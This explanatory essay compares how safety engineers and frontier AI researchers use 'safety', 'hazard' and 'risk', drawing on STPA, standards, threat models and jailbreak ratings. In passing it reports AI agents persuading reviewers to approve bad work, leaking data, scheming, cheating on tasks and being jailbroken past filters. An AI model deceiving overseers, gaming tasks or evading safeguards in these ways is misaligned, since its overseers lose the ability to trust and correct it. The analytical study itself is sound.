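Mylius's analysis shows how staff under pressure to finish their research might wait too long to order the agent shut down. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve work that should have been rejected. Nothing has broken in either case, and an eval of the agent alone would not cover the staff's deadlines.

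He then describes what more than a dozen parts of the developers' safety process could contribute to STPA and gain from it. Threat models help set the scope and supply hazards, and eval results help the analysts judge how the model is likely to behave. In return, the analysis can show which abilities need an eval, where the developer needs a capability threshold, and which emergency procedures are missing. Developers can also use its list of scenarios to check a safety case for gaps.

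Even in this work, Mylius had to explain two meanings of "control" before he could begin. In the original sketch, the word means safeguards that would hold even if an AI system were trying to deceive its developers, whereas in STPA it covers any constraint or command, including a manager's instruction to a colleague.

His exercise shows that an engineer can apply the method to a frontier system and get intelligible results. He did not run a workshop for comparison, so the results may be no better than a good workshop would produce, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things. He expects companies to object that STPA is slow, expensive and subjective. On cost, he points to a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That pilot concerned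 the reliability of online services, where there was no risk of a system deceiving its reviewers. On subjectivity, he replies that expert judgment may be the best available guide when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Many frontier researchers defend their own methods in the same way.

Mylius proposes a fairer test, in which one or two people at an AI company apply STPA to a single threat model and compare their findings with those of the company's existing process. If STPA repeatedly found nothing new, the two vocabularies might still correspond, but developers would have little reason to use the correspondence. Disagreement among the people who match the terms would be a more serious problem, and there are early signs of it. McDermid and colleagues class Google DeepMind's critical capability levels as "particular risks", not hazards. Mylius draws his hazards from a threat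 model and uses capability thresholds to help identify dangerous instructions. Part of the difference arises because STPA defines "hazard" in its own way. But if separate teams of engineers kept matching the same framework's terms to different concepts of their own, it would become hard to believe that the two vocabularies describe stages of a single process.

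## What "safety" is a property of

Two people who disagree about whether an AI model is safe may be answering different questions. One may think only a whole system in use can be safe, while the other applies the word to the model by itself. They may have different harms in mind. Or one may count a system as safe when it does what its designers intended, while the other asks whether doing what they intended would hurt anyone. They can agree on one of these points and still disagree on the others.

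### A model or a system in use

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", such as giving users dangerous information or malfunctioning in costly ways when the stakes are high. A week later, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objected that this definition attributes safety to the wrong thing. Dobbe works at Delft University of Technology on system safety, the part of safety engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how a system's parts interact.

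For a system safety engineer, a system includes operators, users, working procedures and the organisation's aims as well as the software. Whether anyone comes to harm depends on how these parts behave together in a particular environment. A model is one part, so testing it alone cannot establish safety. A test can show how reliable the model is, meaning how consistently it does what its designers require, and Dobbe thinks the report confuses this with safety.

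He takes from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the lesson that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A highly accurate facial recognition system can do grave harm when people use it to marginalise a group. Weather models in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights stay safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden weather changes.

The report's glossary also defines "system", but the definition covers models, interfaces and content filters and leaves out the people. Dobbe thinks that anyone who defines the system this way will overlook remedies outside it, such as training users or banning some uses. He also objects to the order in which developers work. An engineer starts from what the whole system must not do in its setting and derives requirements for each part. Developers of general-purpose models start with a finished model, then put filters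 around it or adjust it, for instance by training it on people's ratings of its answers.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, but his argument about systems supports a weaker conclusion. If only a system in context can be safe, then a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. This doesn't rule out a safe hospital product built on a general-purpose model, because the hospital is a context that someone can describe. Any stronger conclusion depends on his separate claim that these models are so flexible and so hard to understand that products built on them will be hard to make safe, and that a simpler model would be better in many critical settings. That claim may well be right, but it is about engineering, and experience with real products could count against it.

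The two sides are also closer than the title of his reply suggests. He acknowledges that the report mentions the need for system safety, though not in its executive summary. Bloomfield and Rushby say the 2024 interim version correctly states that safety is a property of a system.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards lie in the environment, so it makes sense to discuss safety only once the environment has been specified. That is why the US aviation regulator doesn't certify software by itself. Engineers still expect disciplined coding and thorough testing whatever the software's purpose, just as they expect good metal in an airframe. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance is about this general kind of quality.

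The aviation example is not clear-cut, because the regulator does certify engines and propellers, which are parts. But an engine has one job, and engineers can describe the conditions it will work in before they know which aeroplane it will power. Perhaps whether something is a part matters less than whether anyone can say in advance what it will do and where, which is hard to say for a general-purpose model.

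Frontier researchers can reply that some abilities matter in almost any context. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen would be as worrying in a homework app as in a search engine, because the user decides what to use it for. An engineer asserts or denies that a model keeps the risk of a named harm tolerable in one context at a time. A researcher who calls a model safe without naming a context has to mean that the risk is tolerable in every context that might arise. This is a good claim to make about a model too weak to contribute to the harm at all, and Clymer and colleagues' inability argument is meant to establish it.

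Finding a dangerous ability shows at most that T(*m*, *c*) fails in some context, perhaps one where anyone can use the model without filters. It may still hold in a laboratory where three vetted scientists use the model under supervision. How much the ability matters therefore depends on how far the developer controls the context. A developer loses most of that control if it publishes the model's weights or if someone steals them.

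Bloomfield and Rushby accept that considering the worst cases is plausible when nobody knows how people will use a model. They think developers' commitments around the 2024 Seoul summit do this by assuming hostile surroundings, highly hazardous applications and catastrophic consequences. But they object that nobody explained how those cases were chosen. Other researchers who had looked at healthcare, law and education found quite different hazards, including threats to fairness. Even worst-case reasoning needs a justified list of contexts.

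### Which harms count

Safety engineers have traditionally counted harm to people's health, to property and to the environment, though some use a narrower definition. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, defines harm as physical injury to people and doesn't mention property.

AI researchers and officials often use "safety" to cover much more. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes this change using the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that concepts of harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. People later applied the word to adults in offices, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because the new cases are of a different kind. They also applied it to single or unintended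 acts, which he calls vertical creep because the new cases are milder.

Fearnley and Habli find that the meaning of "safety" has expanded both horizontally and vertically in AI. Horizontally, it now includes systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages people by race, and existential risk, such as the loss of human control over very capable systems. Vertically, it includes mental wellbeing. Engineers have long treated trauma and the overload that makes a pilot miss a warning as safety matters, but researchers now also include anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

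Their quotations from research papers, government documents and campaigning organisations show convincingly that people use the word in all these ways. The quotations are weaker evidence that the concept crept from the engineers' meaning to the others, because Fearnley and Habli don't follow a single community's usage through time. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that some people have defined AI safety by catastrophe for as long as the phrase has existed. If so, that meaning didn't come from engineering, and two groups arrived at the same word separately. Existential risk is also an awkward example of a new *kind* of harm, since human extinction would be physical harm on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that the term also covers the loss of human autonomy, which is a fair point about that part of it.

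Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether widening the meaning of "safety" is good overall. One benefit they see is that people who write safety cases will have to say which harms they mean and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. But if safety covers everything, it is unclear what anyone responsible for it should do. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US agency that protects workers from injury also having to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off staff in work. Fearnley and Habli also mention "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

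Engineers disagree about how wide a range of harms they should address. In the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether their profession could realistically take on the moral, social and economic harms of AI. Bloomfield and Rushby sound readier to try. They list three harms, none of which requires a malicious user or a very advanced model: unemployment caused by systems that are just good enough, worse work from systems that aren't good enough, and a flood of mediocre information that makes people distrust institutions.

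Many frontier researchers concentrate on catastrophe instead. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people say they hold from the one that guides their work. They expect many AI safety researchers, if asked, would agree that the field is about preventing harm from AI. But when Dalrymple and colleagues set out "the AI safety problem" in 2024, they described a threat to the survival of the human species or a permanent loss of human power.

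Each community counts some harms as safety failures that the other leaves out. If a chatbot tells one patient to take a fatal dose of a common medicine, an engineer would see a central example of a safety failure, but the harm may be too small for a frontier framework to cover. If people gradually hand over important decisions to AI systems and can't take them back, many frontier researchers would call that one of the gravest safety failures possible, even if nobody is injured, but an engineer working from ISO 26262 would have no category for it.

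### When a system does what its designers intended

*Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that people want them to have. Some AI researchers treat it as nearly the same as safety. Khlaaf thinks they confuse two kinds of requirement that engineers keep separate. A *system requirement* states what the system should do for the people who want it, and a *safety requirement* limits the harm it may do to anyone while doing so.

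Her example is a self-driving car that needs to turn off a road. The system requirement is that the car moves into the lane for the turn. The safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if that would make any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. That limit is fairly gentle, since a driver braking at this rate from 50 kilometres an hour would take about seven seconds to stop. A car that reaches its lane by cutting in front of a lorry, forcing it to brake harder than that, meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement. If the car waits for a gap and misses the turn, it meets the safety requirement but not the system requirement.

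Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement because people's intentions and values determine what they want from the system. An alignment researcher could object that human values include not forcing lorries to brake, so a fully aligned car would wait. Khlaaf anticipates this objection and argues that even when designers write harm prevention into the goal, somebody still has to assess the risks and oversee the system, because complex systems that meet well-meant specifications cause harm that nobody foresaw.

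The objection holds if "aligned" means aligned with the interests of everyone affected, but not if it means doing what the developer or the user asked. Khlaaf's reply works on either meaning, because it is about how anyone would *know* that the system is harmless. But it doesn't show that alignment is irrelevant to safety. A system that pursues its own goal could also hurt people, and alignment researchers worry about this failure most.

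The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, traces hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or a departure from what the designers intended. Koopman and Widen note that this assumes a car is safe if it carries out its design perfectly, including the measures against risk. Automated driving made that assumption hard to believe, because a camera that is working perfectly can fail to detect a person in an unusual setting, and designers can't list every situation a car will meet on public roads.

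The industry therefore added a second standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or from the system's technical limits. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to shrink the set of hazardous situations nobody has thought of.

Khlaaf's complaint goes further, to cases where the intended behavior is itself dangerous. Koopman and Widen describe a manufacturer that programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, which led to a recall. Nothing had broken, and the software did what its designers wanted. Car engineers had therefore built the mistake Khlaaf finds among AI researchers into their own main standard, so it looks more like a mistake that designers of any kind are prone to than a corruption of engineering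 language.

### Safety, security and deliberate misuse

Engineers often separate safety from security by the direction of the harm. As Bloomfield and Rushby put it, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system. A brake failure that injures a train's passengers is a safety problem, while a break-in to the train's computers is a security problem that may also lead to a safety problem.

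Deliberate misuse of an AI model is harder to place. Consider a person who asks a chatbot for help with planning an attack:

- If the chatbot has no safeguards and simply helps, nobody has harmed the chatbot. All the harm goes outward, so this is a matter of safety.
- If the person first has to trick the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, harm goes in both directions. The trick defeats part of the system, which is a breach of security, and the help that follows endangers other people.
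- If the person steals the model's weights and runs a copy at home, the theft is a security failure for the company. What the copy then does to the public is again a matter of safety.

If the direction of harm distinguishes safety from security, misuse always ends in a safety problem, and it often involves a security problem first. Frontier researchers have taken the term "threat model" from security and applied it to safety. Khlaaf explains that threat modelling in cybersecurity serves to protect a system from what is outside it, but frontier researchers use "threat model" to mean the path by which a model could harm the world.

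Others draw the line by intention. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as the ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" to individuals, environments or institutions. An attacker who uses a chatbot intends the outcome, but the company that made the chatbot does not, so we can't apply the definition to this case until we know whose intention counts. Dobbe raises the same difficulty about accidents. The *International AI Safety Report* describes harm as unintended when users suffer from a malfunction they didn't expect. But developers who know about such malfunctions can foresee the harm, and Dobbe fears that talking about users' intentions shifts responsibility to people who couldn't have prevented the harm.

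A third way is to ask whether there is an adversary. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) writes that safety concerns failures, design flaws and foreseeable misuse, while security concerns attackers who have goals and learn. The table shows where each approach places a person planning an attack.

| Source | What marks out safety | Help with planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
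| Bloomfield and Rushby | Harm goes from the system to its environment | Safety |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The system avoids harmful outputs, including for nefarious purposes | Safety |
| *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | The harm is unintended | Depends on whose intention counts |
| Zhao | The risk doesn't come from an adversary | Security |

Zhao quotes Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction approvingly, but as a concise view rather than a complete definition. The two approaches give the same answers about broken brakes and stolen passwords, which may be why few people notice that they differ on misuse, the case frontier researchers discuss most.

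### One word for both, and the renamed institutes

Some languages use one word for both safety and security. German has *Sicherheit*, Spanish has *seguridad*, and Chinese has *anquan* (安全). Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, argues that this causes trouble in technical work. Chinese researchers know the difference, but they have to explain it each time, and a form or a checklist has no room for explanations. Engineers use a method called "security-informed safety" to study how an attack could undermine a safety case, and its name translates literally into Chinese as "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

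Zhao gives an invented example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazardous situation they identified. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how readily the car detects objects. This is a security threat, and it defeats the safety claim. If the documents call both hazards and security threats *anquan* problems, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask for evidence about the update check. Zhao doesn't cite a real review that went wrong in this way.

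Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security. *Anbao* is already familiar from diplomacy and the protection of people and buildings. Chinese laws and standards already use *anquan* in their titles, which Zhao accepts is the strongest objection. Several national vehicle standards, for example, use "cybersecurity" in their English titles and *anquan* in their Chinese ones. Zhao would leave official names unchanged and have authors add the new term beside them, so it can spread if people find it useful.

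Zhao opens with an English-language example. In November 2023 the British government announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of frontier models. On 14 February 2025 it announced that the body would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the same initials, with national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its work. In the United States, the Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" without replacing it with "security".

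Safety and security are different concepts with different purposes, but the British name change, which Zhao treats as a sign of this, fits the engineers' distinction badly. A criminal who uses a model to defraud people does not harm the model. "National security" means protecting a country and its people, whereas computer security means protecting the system. The institute, now named for security, could still study whether a model helps people build weapons, which an engineer would call a question of safety.

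The new name is better evidence of which harms the government and the institute put first than of what "safety" or "security" means. Fearnley and Habli quote an early description of the institute's work, which listed a system's psychological effects, its influence on democracy and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. "Security" suits those concerns much less well than it suits weapons and crime.

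### Engineers revise their own definition

Some safety engineers want AI developers to adopt the established meaning of "safety", but some of their colleagues want to replace it. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think driverless cars have exposed faults in the established meaning.

Much of their evidence comes from San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them in or around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. Often a car had stopped because it couldn't handle a situation, which lowered the chance of a crash but left a fire engine stuck behind it. Nobody definitively showed that any of these delays had hurt someone. Still, a definition of safety based on injuries from malfunctioning vehicles barely covers a car that lowers its own risk of crashing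 while creating risks for other people.

This leads Koopman and Widen to question the practice of adding up risk. To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians. A new driving system halves total deaths to 50, but pedestrian deaths double to 40. Koopman and Widen expect some of those affected to reject such a system, and they think a definition of safety should be able to account for that objection.

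They would therefore define acceptable safety as meeting a set of *safety constraints*, limits that stakeholders place on risk or other aspects of the system. A cap on total risk would normally be one constraint. Others might forbid the car from breaking traffic law, or limit the risk it shifts onto a vulnerable group. Their definition of a loss includes harm to society at large, and their definition of risk includes *patterns* of losses. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) uses a recall of Tesla's driver assistance as its example of a pattern, listed with 956 crashes and 29 deaths. Koopman and Widen had described the recall as a response to a common theme in the crashes, since investigators had no single reproducible defect to point to.

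A defender of the current definition could say it already covers this. ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and a society may well find it unacceptable to shift deaths onto pedestrians. Koopman and Widen answer that companies that only want to comply will choose the cheapest reading of a definition, which seems realistic. They present their own definitions as the start of a discussion, but they don't say who counts as a stakeholder or what to do when two constraints conflict. For example, if the city refuses the new system to protect pedestrians, 50 more people die each year.

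Koopman and Widen's most surprising change is to remove the environment from the usual definition of a safety case, which refers to a given use in a given environment. They reason that a pilot can decide not to fly into a storm, but a driverless car has to detect for itself when conditions exceed its limits and then respond acceptably. Khlaaf, by contrast, wants developers to specify the operating conditions more fully. The two positions are compatible, since a car can't detect that it has exceeded limits nobody has set. But safety engineers can't simply tell frontier researchers that safety always refers to a known environment when some engineers are removing the environment from their own definitions.

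### Taking the word away

Suppose a developer says that a new model is safe, and an engineer replies that no model can be. Chalmers's test requires them to continue without the words "safe", "unsafe" and "safety". The developer then says, "Even after we trained the model to try, it couldn't help a novice make a pathogen, and we expect that to be true whoever uses it." The engineer says, "Nobody has examined what happens when nurses in a busy clinic act on its wrong answers." Each can accept the other's statement, so their dispute over whether a model can be safe was verbal.

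They may then find that they disagree about other things. The engineer may doubt that the test result will still hold once users connect the model to other software, which is a question of fact. They may also disagree about who should do the work, which a definition can't settle. The engineer may think the company shouldn't sell the model to clinics until someone has examined the nurses' case, while the developer thinks that is the clinics' job.

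If people stopped using the word "safety", the dispute about harms would remain almost unchanged. They would still have to decide whether one institute should study both pathogens and biased hiring software, and how to divide its money between them. This is why Fearnley and Habli regard the scope of the word as political. A government that narrows the scope is setting priorities, and its critics can object to those priorities in plain terms.

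There is less disagreement about intention. Almost everyone would accept that a machine can injure a bystander while doing exactly what its designers wanted. People still disagree about whether a system with good enough goals would need an outside assessment of its risks. Khlaaf says that it always would. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers might one day rely on trustworthy AI advisers, which leaves more room for the systems themselves to help with the assessment.

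Everyone here wants attacks prevented, but whether misuse is called safety or security affects who works on it, because organisations assign work by label. If it counts as safety, it goes to people who analyse hazards and estimate how often things go wrong, and if it counts as security, it goes to people who consider what a determined opponent would try next. A developer needs both, because an attack can invalidate a safety claim, as in Zhao's car example.

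## What "hazard" and "risk" refer to

For safety engineers, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability and severity of that harm. People in frontier AI safety use both words more loosely. By "hazard" they may mean a model's ability, a weakness in its filters, or an attack that someone is planning with its help. By "risk" they may mean a probability and a severity, a topic such as biological weapons, or the difference one model makes given that others already exist.

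### Finding the hazard in one scenario

A company trains a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. It releases the model with filters meant to block requests for that kind of help. A man with no scientific training phrases his questions in a way that gets past the filters. He follows the model's instructions for several months, produces the pathogen and releases it, and people fall ill.

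Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the clearest hazard is the pathogen, which corresponds to the painkiller in the syringe pump. But the model and the man are also potential sources of harm, and the definition doesn't specify how far back in the chain of causes to look. Engineers settle this by deciding what system they are analysing, and a vaccine maker would decide differently from an AI company.

Khlaaf defines hazards in terms of the system, as conditions that can result in it producing harm to health, life, assets or the environment. Her example is a language model that generates text biased against some groups. The equivalent in the scenario is a model that gives a novice correct instructions for making a pathogen.

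STPA, the method Mylius applied to an AI agent, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. One of Mylius's hazards is an agent sending confidential data to outsiders. For the pathogen, the hazard would be the model giving out working instructions, and the worst-case conditions would include someone who intends to use them. An ability that the filters successfully block is not a hazard in this sense. Mylius converts each hazard into a rule against it, such as "the agent must not send confidential data to outsiders". Engineers can design a system to follow a rule about its own states, but they can't control the person who intends to misuse the instructions.

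The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in 2024 to help governments report what goes wrong with AI. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. An *AI hazard* is an event, a circumstance or a series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Under these definitions, the man's months of work with the model are a hazard, and they become an incident when the first person falls ill. If the police had caught him a week earlier, the OECD would call the case a hazard, while many engineers would call it a near miss.

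The 2025 glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* also includes events, defining a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A model that nobody has yet misused is neither, although frontier researchers test such models. Disaster researchers use "hazard" for whatever strikes people, such as a flood or, in this case, the spreading pathogen.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, locates the hazard in the model. The company measures how people could misuse a model, how well its safeguards hold, and how AI agents behave while working for users. Gray Swan (2026) also listed tests for bias and data protection when it launched the tracker in December.

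| Definition | The hazard in the scenario |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | The pathogen or the model, depending on which system the engineer is analysing |
| Khlaaf | A model that gives a novice correct instructions |
| STPA, as in Mylius | The state in which the model is giving out working instructions |
| OECD | The man's work with the model, until someone falls ill |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The man's attempt to make the pathogen, or its release |
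| Disaster research | The spreading pathogen |
| Gray Swan | The model's ability to help, and the weakness of its filters |

People who hold these definitions could agree on everything that happened and in what order. But what they call the hazard affects where they look for remedies, because engineers try to remove a hazard before they try to contain it. If the hazard is the model's ability, removing it means keeping dangerous biology out of the training data, which Feakins and colleagues think developers cannot fully do at the scale of modern training. If the hazard is the pathogen, the same principle suggests checks on companies that sell DNA.

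### Can an ability be a hazard?

Engineers do classify dangerous things by what they *could* do, so an ability can be treated as a hazard even though it does nothing until someone uses it. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories largely by how much harm their radioactive material could cause in an uncontrolled release, before accounting for any safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would similarly have government agencies set "AI hazard levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, test the levels against real incidents, and specify the safeguards for each.

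The nuclear precedent is a good reason to let frontier researchers call an ability a hazard, but a model's abilities are harder to measure than nuclear material. The operators of a nuclear site can weigh their plutonium, and physicists know what a kilogram of it can do. An eval shows only part of what a model can do, and a new way of prompting may reveal more.

Engineers have tried to translate the frontier terms, with different results. McDermid and colleagues call Google DeepMind's critical capability levels "particular risks" and stress that an ability can be harmless, useful or dangerous depending on the application. A model that can acquire resources and run more copies of itself might use them to produce pictures of cats, or to search for biological signs of cancer. They also suggest that the ability to speed up AI research is a potential *common cause*, an underlying condition that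 could bring about several other dangers at once.

Feakins and colleagues instead match "threat model" with what Guide 51 calls a hazardous event. This doesn't strictly contradict McDermid and colleagues, because a threat model and a capability level differ. But neither match is close. A particular risk begins with something breaking, like an aircraft engine, whereas an AI model that explains how to grow a pathogen is working. A threat model describes the whole path from the AI model to the outbreak, while a hazardous event is one point on that path.

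Feakins and colleagues don't follow their own matching of terms either. The two "hazardous events" in their case study are the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Both are conditions rather than events, so they are hazards by the Guide 51 definitions the paper quotes.

A longer translation would work better, in which the ability is the hazard, the failure of the filters is a hazardous event, and the threat model is the sequence that connects them to the harm. The threat model is then similar to STPA's "loss scenario", which describes how a dangerous instruction and then a hazard could come about. An analyst would still have to describe the sequence for a particular setting, as McDermid and colleagues want.

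### Probability, objectives or vulnerability

The European Union's AI Act defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does, by probability and severity. To apply this to the pathogen, someone would have to estimate the number of people *N* who try in a year, and then three chances for each person: *f*, that they get past the filters; *w*, that the instructions then work; and *r*, that they release the pathogen and cause an outbreak. The expected number of outbreaks a year is

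*N* × *f* × *w* × *r*

Gray Swan's tests mainly help estimate *f*. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan reports a 6.2% chance that a single attack seeking help with biological weapons breaks the safeguards. Someone who made 20 independent attempts would then have a 1 − 0.938²⁰, or about 72%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may close the account after the third. Even a perfectly accurate value for *f* would not be a risk in the AI Act's sense, because it leaves out how many people want to try and whether the answers would help them.

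Article 3 of the Act also defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The article therefore uses "risk" for both a quantity and a class of dangers.

ISO 31000, a general standard on how organisations manage risk, defines risk very differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. This definition has also figured in a European dispute over AI standards. For the company, such effects would include an outbreak, a fine, or the loss of subscriptions from biologists who find its filters too strict. The risk therefore depends on whose objectives are considered. If the company buys insurance against lawsuits, it reduces the risk to its own finances but not the probability of an outbreak. Khlaaf warns that people confuse risk *management*, a continuous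 process that covers all of an organisation's risks, with risk *assessment*, which examines a system.

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and often calculate it by multiplying the three. A flood on an empty plain harms nobody because nobody is exposed, and a flood under houses on stilts does little damage because the houses are not very vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues have applied this division to machine learning research. In the scenario, exposure is how many people the pathogen reaches, and vulnerability depends on their immunity and hospitals. An analyst who uses the division will think of vaccines and ventilation, which they would not think of from an eval of the model.

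*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses three different parts: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables it. The man is the source, and the model's knowledge of biology is the capability. All three parts concern how the harm begins. None covers how badly the town would suffer, unless the analyst counts the town's hospitals as part of the environment.

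Developers also use "risk" to name a subject area. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction as "catastrophic risks", and McDermid and colleagues remark that one could also see these as capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, separates capabilities from risks more carefully. It describes capability assessments as a search for abilities that "could increase the risk of high-severity harms". An engineer could accept that wording because it treats the ability as a cause of risk and leaves the size of the risk to be worked out.

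### When only large harms count

Some frontier documents count a harm only if it is large enough. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An outbreak that killed 60 people would be above California's threshold but far below Clymer and colleagues'. An outbreak that killed 40 and injured nobody else would be below both, although the model, the man and the instructions might be the same as in an outbreak that killed thousands.

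Feakins and colleagues ask how such floors affect the idea of a hazard. Their example is *goal misspecification*, which they regard as a well-established hazard, in which developers give a system a goal that differs from what they want. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when it causes billions of dollars in damage, or when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths. They also ask whether it is a hazard only in a superintelligent system that is deliberately scheming, and who decides these questions.

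Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a potential source of harm is a hazard however small the harm turns out to be on a given day. Engineers consider severity later, when they estimate the risk. A minimum severity can therefore limit which outcomes a document covers, which is how Clymer and colleagues use theirs, but it can't determine what is a hazard. A law such as SB 53 specifies which harms a developer must address under that law, but the developer can still look at others.

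Floors keep a company from giving every rude answer the attention it gives to pathogens, which would protect nobody. But large accidents are rare, so engineers learn much of what they know from small ones with the same causes, and a floor can exclude these. If the man had infected only himself, a developer that recorded nothing below a thousand deaths would have discarded the best evidence anyone had about whether the instructions work. Engineers avoid this with a *hazard log*, a running record of hazards and what the organisation is doing about them. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers already publish much of the material for one. A developer could log hazards of any severity and still use a floor in its safety case.

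Gray Swan already records small failures to help study large ones. It classifies cheating by AI agents on ordinary tasks as "loss of control", although most of the cheating it measures would not injure anyone. At launch, it reported that the models least prone to cheating, from Anthropic and OpenAI, cheated in 0.7% to 9.5% of runs. Whether an agent that cheats on small tasks is more likely to escape human control is an open factual question, and nobody could study it with data from catastrophes alone.

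### What a "very low" risk might be

SB 53 applies to "foreseeable and material" risks but doesn't specify a probability. Anthropic's 2026 system cards rate some risks "very low" and others "low". OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 rated each Preparedness Framework category low or medium.

Such words can stand for numbers. In her example of the biased language model, Khlaaf rates the likelihood as "occasional", which she defines as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. She rates the severity as "critical", which includes injuries to several people. The probability range is wide, and it is unclear from the example whether it applies per answer, per user or per year. Still, the range is specific enough for a critic to dispute, for example by arguing that the true figure is one in a million.

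When a term such as "very low" has no numerical band, readers supply their own. One may take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. If the harm is an outbreak that would kill a million people, the first reader expects 10,000 deaths on average and the second expects one. Readers may also differ over whether "low" describes the probability or the whole risk. A writer might call a 1 in 50 chance of the outbreak "low" because the outbreak is unlikely. But with a million possible deaths, the whole risk would be low only if the probability were minute.

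A risk rating can be informative even without a numerical estimate. If a developer calls a risk "very low" for one model and "low" for its successor, readers learn that the developer thinks the danger has grown. A rating may also mean that staff looked for a way the model could lead to the harm and found none that worked. This is useful if they say how hard they looked, because a developer that had barely tested its model could honestly report the same result. OpenAI's ratings in 2024 depended largely on what the model could do, so a "low" risk meant roughly that the model was weak in the area being rated.

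Feakins and colleagues point out that both communities accept qualitative judgment and that most analyses in frontier safety cases rely on it, so engineers can't object to it in itself. Numbers can also be misleading. One of the paper's examples of risk reduction is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In tests, this work reduced the rate of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That doesn't show that a catastrophe has become ten times less likely, because the remaining cases may be the dangerous ones, or the model may behave differently outside the tests.

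### A severity score that falls as rivals improve

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores jailbreaks that make a model useful for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three. "Capability gain" and "capability scope" measure severity, while "ease of deployment" and "ease of discovery" measure likelihood. The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on this first version in the meantime.

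An engineer would recognise the Forum's headings, but the Forum means different things by them. Likelihood means how easily someone could find and use the jailbreak, and leaves out how many people will do so and how often anyone will be harmed. Severity depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do that wasn't already possible. Capability gain matters most, because it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. If a jailbroken model can knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, but attackers can already buy that service on the black market, the gain is zero, even though the website still goes offline.

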